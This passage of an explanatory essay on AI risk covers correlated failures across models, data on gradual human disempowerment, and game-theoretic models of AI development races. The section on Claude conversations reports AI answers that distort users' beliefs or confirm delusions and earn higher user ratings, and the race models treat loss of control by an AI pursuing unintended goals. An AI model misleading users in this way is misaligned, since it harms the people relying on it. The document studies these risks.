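The city loses the same amount of service on average either way, and the shared model causes outages on fewer days. But outages do more harm when they coincide, because working services can make up for a failed one. When dispatch fails, people can still drive to a hospital if the hospital and the traffic lights are working. If harm grows with the square of the number of services down, it averages 0.109 a day with separate models and 1 a day with the shared one, about nine times as much.

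A shared model can still be a reasonable choice if it is reliable enough. If it failed only a tenth as often, average harm would drop to 0.1 a day, roughly level with the separate models. The choice depends on how much reliability the city gains and how steeply harm rises when failures coincide. Even limited sharing can make services fail together. If ten vendors supplied ten different models but a common data centre caused a tenth of each service's downtime, the city would still lose all ten services on about one day in a thousand.

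### Do different models fail together?

Real AI models fall between the two columns. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

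Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants independently and at random, the share would have been 0.3%. Some of those people may have been poor candidates, so the gap may not be entirely due to error.

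In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. They scored how often pairs of models made the same mistakes, on a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (the maximum). Pairs that wrote in the most similar ways scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might remove about half of the agreement beyond chance, though the study shows an association and not the effect of a deliberate choice.

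*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These correlations are less striking than they look, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all the models. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

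*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that two models can fail together merely because a question is hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement vanished, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they also found a flaw in this correction. Researchers infer difficulty from how many models fail, so if all the models are alike, their shared blind spots look like hard questions. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data can't settle whether models fail together because they are alike or because the questions are hard.

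The cause of shared AI errors matters less for fragility than the dispute over it suggests. If ten services all mishandle the same unusual storm, the city is in trouble whether the storm was hard to handle or the services used similar models. The cause does determine whether buying different models would help. Shared errors on exam questions are also a poor guide to the risk of simultaneous outages, which usually need a common trigger such as a bad update.

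Buyers have little reason to seek out variety on their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because the organisations all make the same errors. Equally accurate models that make different mistakes often exist, but standard training doesn't reliably produce them. A second copy of the same model is no substitute for a different one, since it has the same faults.

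### Skills, speed and suppliers

When a computer fails, a person who knows the work can often take over. Manheim points out that this fallback disappears unnoticed as owners scrap old equipment and experienced workers retire. If the service fails at a dairy farm that moved its ordering online years ago, the staff may not know what feed they have or how much they usually buy. By the time a hidden flaw appears, the software may have been upgraded four or five times since anyone could last run the farm without it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, adds that AI can displace local knowledge that communities rely on to manage their land. How quickly people lose such skills has to be measured, but fragility depends on whether enough people keep them to run essential services for a few weeks.

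Human skill also helps only if people have time to use it. Kasirzadeh describes trading systems that react to one another so quickly that a small fall in prices could become a crash before anyone understood what was happening. Competition makes this hard to avoid, because a firm that waits for human approval trades later than one that doesn't. Stock exchanges partly solve this by automatically halting trading after sharp falls. That works because closing a market for fifteen minutes does little harm, but an electricity grid or an air-defence system can't safely be shut down for that long.

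Buyers who use several vendors may still depend on a single company further up the supply chain. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which monitors the global financial system, warns that generative AI relies on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models. A joint international AI project could become another such supplier. The FSB also finds these dependencies particularly hard to monitor because data are scarce and AI systems keep changing. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged financial institutions to make sure that they could recover from attacks and that their critical suppliers were resilient.

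In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers around the world. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. AI played no part, and technicians restored most of the machines within days, partly by fixing them one at a time by hand. The outage shows how widely a shared fault can spread, though such events usually fall far short of collapse.

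### How fragility and disempowerment affect each other

A fragile society may still govern itself. A democracy with lively elections might depend on one company's model for its hospitals, payments and water. Its voters could order a change, but they could also lose all three services if the model failed. A disempowered society, by contrast, may be very stable. If several unrelated AI systems ran the ministries and each could take over from another, no single fault would stop the government, and people might live comfortably without any say in how they were governed.

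Permanent disempowerment requires some stability, because people would have repeated chances to replace a system that kept breaking down. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that the feedback that returns a system to normal after a disturbance can also trap it in a bad state. Making AI-run institutions more robust could therefore reduce the risk of breakdown but prolong disempowerment.

Fragility and gradual disempowerment can also make each other worse. A government can't credibly threaten to switch off its AI supplier's systems if its hospitals would stop working within hours without them, so fragility weakens its bargaining position. After a serious failure, officials might also give emergency powers to whichever system could restore order fastest, and then struggle to take them back. Disempowerment can in turn make a society more fragile. Trained reserve staff and paper records cost money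 every year and are rarely needed, and the people who would suffer most without them have the strongest reason to insist on them. If gradual disempowerment means the economy and the state no longer need those people, governments have less reason to listen to them.

A second AI supplier makes a service less fragile but gives citizens no more influence over it. Employing people who can run the service themselves makes it less fragile and gives citizens more influence, but this is more expensive, and competition to adopt AI is more likely to eliminate it.

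### Has technology made societies more resilient?

The historical record is the obvious objection to the idea that dependence on AI could make societies fragile. Bostrom himself calls the overall effect of inventions so far "overwhelmingly positive", and notes that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years. Connections between places expose people to risks, but also protect them. A village that ate only its own harvest starved when the harvest failed, unless it had a railway and could buy grain from elsewhere.

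AI may strengthen this protection. The FSB expects it to improve fraud detection and cyber defence, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites a recommendation that societies use AI to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks. If AI found software faults faster than programmers introduced them, it would undercut Manheim's assumption that weaknesses stay hidden. He accepts that this could reverse the trend, and that modern computer networks are already both efficient and robust.

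Manheim answers that engineers made those networks robust against the faults they expected, with as few backups as that required. Unexpected faults still get past these defenses. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of security flaws that affected processors from competing manufacturers because they all used the same time-saving technique. The historical record is also too short to provide much evidence about rare disasters. A civilization with a 1-in-500 chance of collapse each year would still have about a two-in-three chance of lasting two centuries without collapsing.

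A stronger reply starts from why past societies coped. Manheim argues that people have long made up for the brittleness of their machines by improvising when something broke. Earlier technology left those people in place, so its good record is a weaker guide to what would happen if AI replaced them. An AI system that can run a waterworks may also be able to repair it, but not if the fault is in the AI itself or in something it shares with the system doing the repairs.

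## What measurements and surveys show about human influence so far

If people were losing influence to AI in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, employers would need fewer people for work that AI can do, and wages would shrink as a share of national income. People would leave more of their decisions to AI and sometimes regret it. Professionals who relied on AI would do worse work when they had to work without it, and voters would find it harder to change what their governments do. The best recent data cover hiring, personal reliance and skill, but not politics.

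### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment each month from January 2021 to June 2026 at American firms that use the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do, divided them into five groups, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

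Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

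The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Dismissals didn't rise, and the share of young people leaving exposed jobs fell. A drop in hiring is easy to miss, and it is hard to resist because people a company never hired can't strike against it.

AI's effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which work tasks people bring to its model Claude, and on whether they hand a task over or work through it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but showed no such pattern where they mostly work with Claude. The disempowerment argument depends on this distinction, since AI that makes an extra worker more useful gives that worker more bargaining power.

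Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and give several reasons for caution. One is that exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic, so part of their later decline only reversed that boom. They estimate that since mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed jobs have lost about 30 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed jobs. About 13 of those points returned exposed jobs to their pre-pandemic position, and the other 17 took them below it.

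Large firms are also overrepresented in the payroll sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was only about 2 points in 2024, and could have been zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Results from the two sources are very similar for professional, information and financial firms, but opposite for education, health and public administration. AI could therefore be having a large effect on young office workers and a small one on young workers as a whole.

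### Remote work as a rival explanation

Young people's job prospects have worsened outside the United States too. In Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, early-career workers' share of new hires is roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to a study of 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements reported by Fortune (2026). The study, *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), argues that economists have been too quick to blame AI.

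Lambert and Schindler mainly argue that AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. When they looked at either one alone, high exposure predicted a fall of around 5 points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring because managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners from a distance. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

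The timing gives them some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, since one team used payrolls and the other used online professional profiles and job advertisements. In the payroll data, allowing for education makes much more difference than allowing for remote work:

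| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22–25-year-olds, most exposed group minus least exposed | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

The lower rows adjust for education. If a degree mostly reflects the textbook knowledge that AI replaces, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. If graduates have had trouble for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figures are closer to the truth.

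Other studies have found mixed results. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, reports that several researchers have found similar harm to young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler summarise the study as finding little effect on earnings or hours by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

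AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026 and is largest where people use AI to replace work. Nobody can yet say how much of the fall it explains. Even if it explained all of it, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so the effect on total employment would be small, and employers still need about as many people as before. Base pay has also barely changed with exposure to AI, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares. None of these studies tracks wages as a share of national income, which would more directly measure how much the economy depends on human work.

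The fall in junior hiring could matter more later. Whatever the cause, firms that don't train juniors now will have fewer people in 2040 who know the work well enough to check an AI system. Lambert and Schindler are fairly hopeful, because managers can learn to supervise remote beginners better, but that won't help much if AI is the main cause of the fall.

### What people hand over to an AI assistant

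Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that nearly half of American workers had begun using AI by 2025. But adoption figures are a poor measure of influence, because they count a lawyer who uses AI to look up cases the same as one who signs whatever it drafts. Even if AI wrote all of a company's software, the managers might still decide what the company makes.

*Who's in Charge?* looks more closely at what people hand over to AI. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". *Who's in Charge?* calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, someone who loves a forest might ask an AI to write her objection to a building project,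 then send it even though it misstates her view.

Being empowered under this definition is quite different from having influence over institutions. A prisoner would count as empowered if he understood his situation and acted on his own values, but a president whose AI had deceived him would not. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values.

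Researchers used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values. A conversation in which the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, would count as severe. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe cases in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer.

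The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. Some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking an AI's advice often don't return to the conversation to say so.

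Moderate or severe potential for people to surrender their judgement was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%), which made up about 40% of all use. The risk in this sample was therefore highest in people's private lives, whereas the disempowerment argument is mostly about work, culture and government.

The most worrying result comes from a separate collection of conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. Customers can't be relied on to penalize an assistant for misleading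 them if they don't notice it.

A company that trained its AI to maximise such ratings might therefore make the problem worse. *Who's in Charge?* tested whether a preference model, which scores an AI's answers during training, favours disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had an ordinary preference model choose the best. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. This kind of training seems neither to cause much of the problem nor to correct it.

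Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't claim to know whether this reflects a real change in behaviour or a change in who leaves ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, people have less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations may make up more of the sample.

The measurements are also imprecise. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater could confuse mild with moderate every time and still meet that standard. The data cover one company's product and treat each conversation separately, so they can't show whether anyone became more dependent over months.

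### Skills when the AI is switched off

Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying whether doctors lose skills by using AI, because they search for the same growths with and without it. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors became worse at working without AI.

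In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, Budzyń and a co-author told GI & Hepatology News in an article on The Hospitalist's website.

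Differences in patients or season may explain part of the drop, since the study only compared two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

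| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was 31.9% earlier and 36.3% later, but this difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients. Six of the 13 doctors finished with a lower rate than they started with, and five finished with a higher one.

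The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on a tool that gave them no measurable help. And the trial could have missed a modest loss, partly because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

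*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later performance. This goes against the concern that people who learn a job with AI from the start might never acquire the skill, but the study covered only six doctors and used past records instead of a trial.

None of these three studies randomly assigned doctors to work or train with AI. Doctors in all three still carried out every procedure, so the results may not apply to jobs that AI takes over completely. A society that had stopped practising a skill for ten years would find it much harder to manage without AI than doctors who lost an on-screen aid.

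### What AI researchers expect

Researchers have forecast the long-term outcome, which present-day data can't show. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents put the probability at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

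We can learn very little about gradual disempowerment from that figure, because the question combines several outcomes. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that a rogue AI kills everyone and no chance of a slow decline would answer 10%, and so would one who thinks extinction is impossible but sees a 10% chance that people slowly and permanently lose control of their institutions. These two researchers disagree about which outcome is possible and would want different policies. Someone who expects people to live comfortably but without power must also decide whether that is "severe".

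In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, one expert who had worked on "Gradual Disempowerment" wrote that humanity could lose everything quickly to a rogue AI or more slowly through gradual disempowerment. The expert thought such an outcome could be more likely than not, but didn't say how much of the risk came from each.

The answers also change with the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question, and Scientific American objects to its framing. The effect of wording was far larger for automation. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are not identical, but the difference between them hardly justifies a gap of 69 years.

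A newer poll has the same problem and a much smaller sample. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25% to extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Attendees of such a summit are probably more worried than most AI researchers, so the higher figure doesn't show that opinion in the field has shifted. It would be more useful to ask separately about extinction, a sudden seizure of power by AI, and a gradual loss of influence without such a seizure, and then to ask how likely people would be to recover from each.

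### Political control and permanence

The hiring data are evidence about whether institutions need people's work, and the studies of Claude users and doctors are evidence about whether people keep their judgement and skills. None of this evidence shows whether voters are losing control of governments. To find out, researchers could record how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations and what happens to the officials who do. They could also measure how long a newly elected government takes to change an automated benefits system, and compare that with how long the same reform takes in an office run by people.

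Whether a loss is permanent is harder to observe, because the only real test is to try to reverse it. The Norwegian trial did this on a tiny scale, and the doctors performed about as well as before. But they had never stopped performing colonoscopies, and no rival hospital was competing for their patients. A ministry or a bank could run a tougher test by working without its AI systems for a week each year. If the staff got less done each time, that would be early evidence that the loss was becoming difficult to reverse.

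## Models of how competition sets the speed of development

The speed at which competing developers improve AI partly determines how much time institutions have to prepare for it, or to find out whether they could still manage without it. A game in which each developer can only be careful or fast shows why developers hurry, but not how much. In more detailed models, developers can choose any level of safety or speed, so we can work out how their choices change with the number of competitors, the size of the prize and the danger.

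### A race decided by capability and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

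A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because who wins matters only if the AI succeeds. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

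s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skipping precautions then does less to make up for a lack of ability.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, so teams can differ up to twice as much in capability as in safety.

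| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If all capabilities are public, the leader has to cut its safety level until the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it. That level equals the leader's lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a leader that is ahead by 0.3 in a race with enmity 1 takes a 70% risk of disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models competing states, later qualified this result. States that learn about each other's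 capabilities may discover that one is far ahead, and then they compete less.

Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large race is unlikely to be weak. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

In most cases, though, fewer and friendlier teams are safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects. In the table, going from five hostile teams to two less hostile ones lowers the risk from 67% to 23% when all capabilities are public. This supports merging, but it assumes that a merged team behaves like any other single team, with no rivalry left inside it. The model also leaves out time, since teams choose how careful to be only once, so we can't use it to estimate how many months of preparation a race takes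 away.

### A model with a clock

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures the effect of racing in months. He models what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In Gan's model, each developer divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a developer chooses only how much to devote to capability research. At full speed it uses 50%, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving that share to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months, partly because compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and partly because research has diminishing returns, so four times the research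 compute only doubles the pace.

The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control, most likely because an AI pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Some of the danger comes from using a capable system, and grows with each month of use. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and grows with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both, and in Gan's main scenario, a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

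Slowing down therefore reduces risk by letting developers reach each level knowing more about safety, but adds risk by keeping them there for more months. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total danger over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). An H of 1.39, for example, means a 75% probability. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H, so a V of 1% means a reduction of 0.01.

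### When a developer accepts another month

Suppose first that a common rule delays every developer by a month. They all collect their payoffs a month later, which costs them a fraction r of the value. Gan sets this discount rate at 0.25% a month. Nobody's chance of winning changes, because they all arrive together. The rule that serves the developers' joint interest therefore accepts another month as long as

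V ≥ r

Now suppose one of N equal developers considers delaying alone for a month. It creates only 1/N of the industry's danger, so its delay lowers H by V/N. It still loses r because it is paid later, and it becomes less likely to win commercial leadership, which the model treats as a prize worth Π. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business worth B whether or not it wins the prize.

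The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards arriving early. A one-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a month's lead improves the odds by about 8% and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time. If κ were 0, the winner would be chosen at random, regardless of arrival dates.

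When all N are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and delaying alone by a month lowers that chance by κ(N − 1)/N². To find out how much this matters to the developer, multiply by the prize Π and divide by everything the developer expects to get, Π/N + B. The result is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of all the value at stake. The developer accepts the month only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

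Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers and π = 0.5, Nr is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The racing developer's threshold is therefore about 8.3% a month, 33 times the common rule's 0.25%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because each developer ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and the contest adds the remaining 7.5 points.

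If taking one more month would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.02, developers following a common rule would take it, but a racing developer would refuse even if it completely agreed with the others about the danger.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan assumes that V rises as developers put more into research, so a higher threshold means a faster race. His main scenario gives these results:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
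|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but the takeoff still ends after 69 months because compute keeps doubling. By then, compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of it is more than a developer's entire stock at the start. Investors probably wouldn't pay for so many chips while AI barely improved for years. If they didn't, the takeoff would take even longer under the same rule.

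Limiting the delay to 12 months is politically more plausible. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026, China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. A one-year delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the unlimited rule. That reduction is well worth having, but the probability of catastrophe is still close to 50%.

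Removing the contest alone closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. That share depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. If each developer counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, research would fall to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. Removing the contest would then close only 39% of the 69-point gap. The two forces reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger is willing to take three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

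### The number of developers

A fourth developer would add another rival whose prize the others could take, and each developer would bear a smaller share of the danger it creates. If the prize stays the same size, the threshold is 5.0% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two developers spend 11% of their compute on research, take about 28 months and face a 53% risk. Four or five developers spend 95%, the most the model allows, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% risk. In this scenario, going from three developers to two lowers the risk almost as much as a common rule that can delay development by at most a year.

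These figures assume that total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also considers the case where each additional developer adds its own full share of danger. Each developer may then race less hard as rivals are added, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one developer to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different setup. Its firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each developer keeps its own compute as rivals are added and can't move it into safety. Because the setups differ, the agreement between the models gives their conclusion slight support. It isn't evidence about real companies, since both models assume that arriving first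 brings an advantage and that speed is dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, company leaders who warn of disaster while investing billions may be sincere.

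The critical number also matters for compute policy. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A government that had already merged several developers into one or two might therefore worsen the outcome by rationing their chips.

### One developer holds back

The two models differ on what happens when a single company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its competitors to slow down too if its commitment is credible. In Gan's model, competitors may slow down or speed up. One developer's slowdown improves its rivals' odds, which gives them less reason to hurry if the prize is most of what they hope to gain. If their existing business matters more, they speed up. For small changes, the dividing line between these responses is Π/B = N(N − 2), which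 is 3 for three developers. Gan's main scenario has exactly this ratio, so a slight slowdown by one company has no effect on the others' speed.

If one of the three companies slows down drastically, cutting its research to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two go from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The company that held back would also give up much of its chance at the prize, and it could regain some of that chance at any time by speeding up again.

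### Sharing every finding at once

One result in Gan's paper covers a case close to pooled development. The companies stay separate, but every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from one shared frontier. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source.

The contest disappears because nobody can get ahead. Each developer wins with probability 1/N, however much research it does. The hazard externality disappears for a different reason. If one developer does a little more research, it moves the shared frontier by 1/N of what the whole industry would achieve by doing the same. Everyone arrives sooner by that fraction, and everyone's danger rises by it. The developer therefore compares r/N with V/N. The two Ns cancel, and it accepts another month of delay whenever

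V ≥ r

This is the same condition as under the common rule, although nobody has imposed a rule. Removing only the contest would leave the threshold at Nr, three times as high.

A joint project whose members hold fixed, equal shares meets the same condition without releasing its work publicly, because they too work from one frontier.

Gan names three problems with real releases. They are usually delayed, which gives the publishing company a head start. With his numbers, a three-month lead would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.25. Companies also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry again. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

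Gan's model can also be used to estimate how much an outside rival would matter to a joint project. If two of his three developers pooled their work and the third did not, the situation would resemble his two-developer race, where the risk is 53%. This estimate is rough, because his two developers are equal in size and a pool would be larger than the outsider.

Sharing might also slow research for a reason that Gan's model doesn't include. The AI Futures Project points out that a company whose research is public pays the full cost while its competitors share the benefit. In a purely American scheme, it would make only safety research public, because publishing everything could reveal technical secrets to Chinese developers. It favours making all AI research public only under an international agreement.

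*The IAEA Solution*, an earlier model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, has the leader share some of its discoveries with a trailing rival in exchange for the rival giving up one dangerous kind of technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Gan's model assumes that all developers are equal, so his result doesn't explain why a company that was well ahead would give up its lead. A leader might agree if it feared a catastrophe enough, or if it received more than an equal share, but shares would be hard to negotiate when each side had its own estimate of who was ahead.

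### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development or change N, r, κ or π, so the model's racing threshold stays at 8.3% and the race doesn't slow down.

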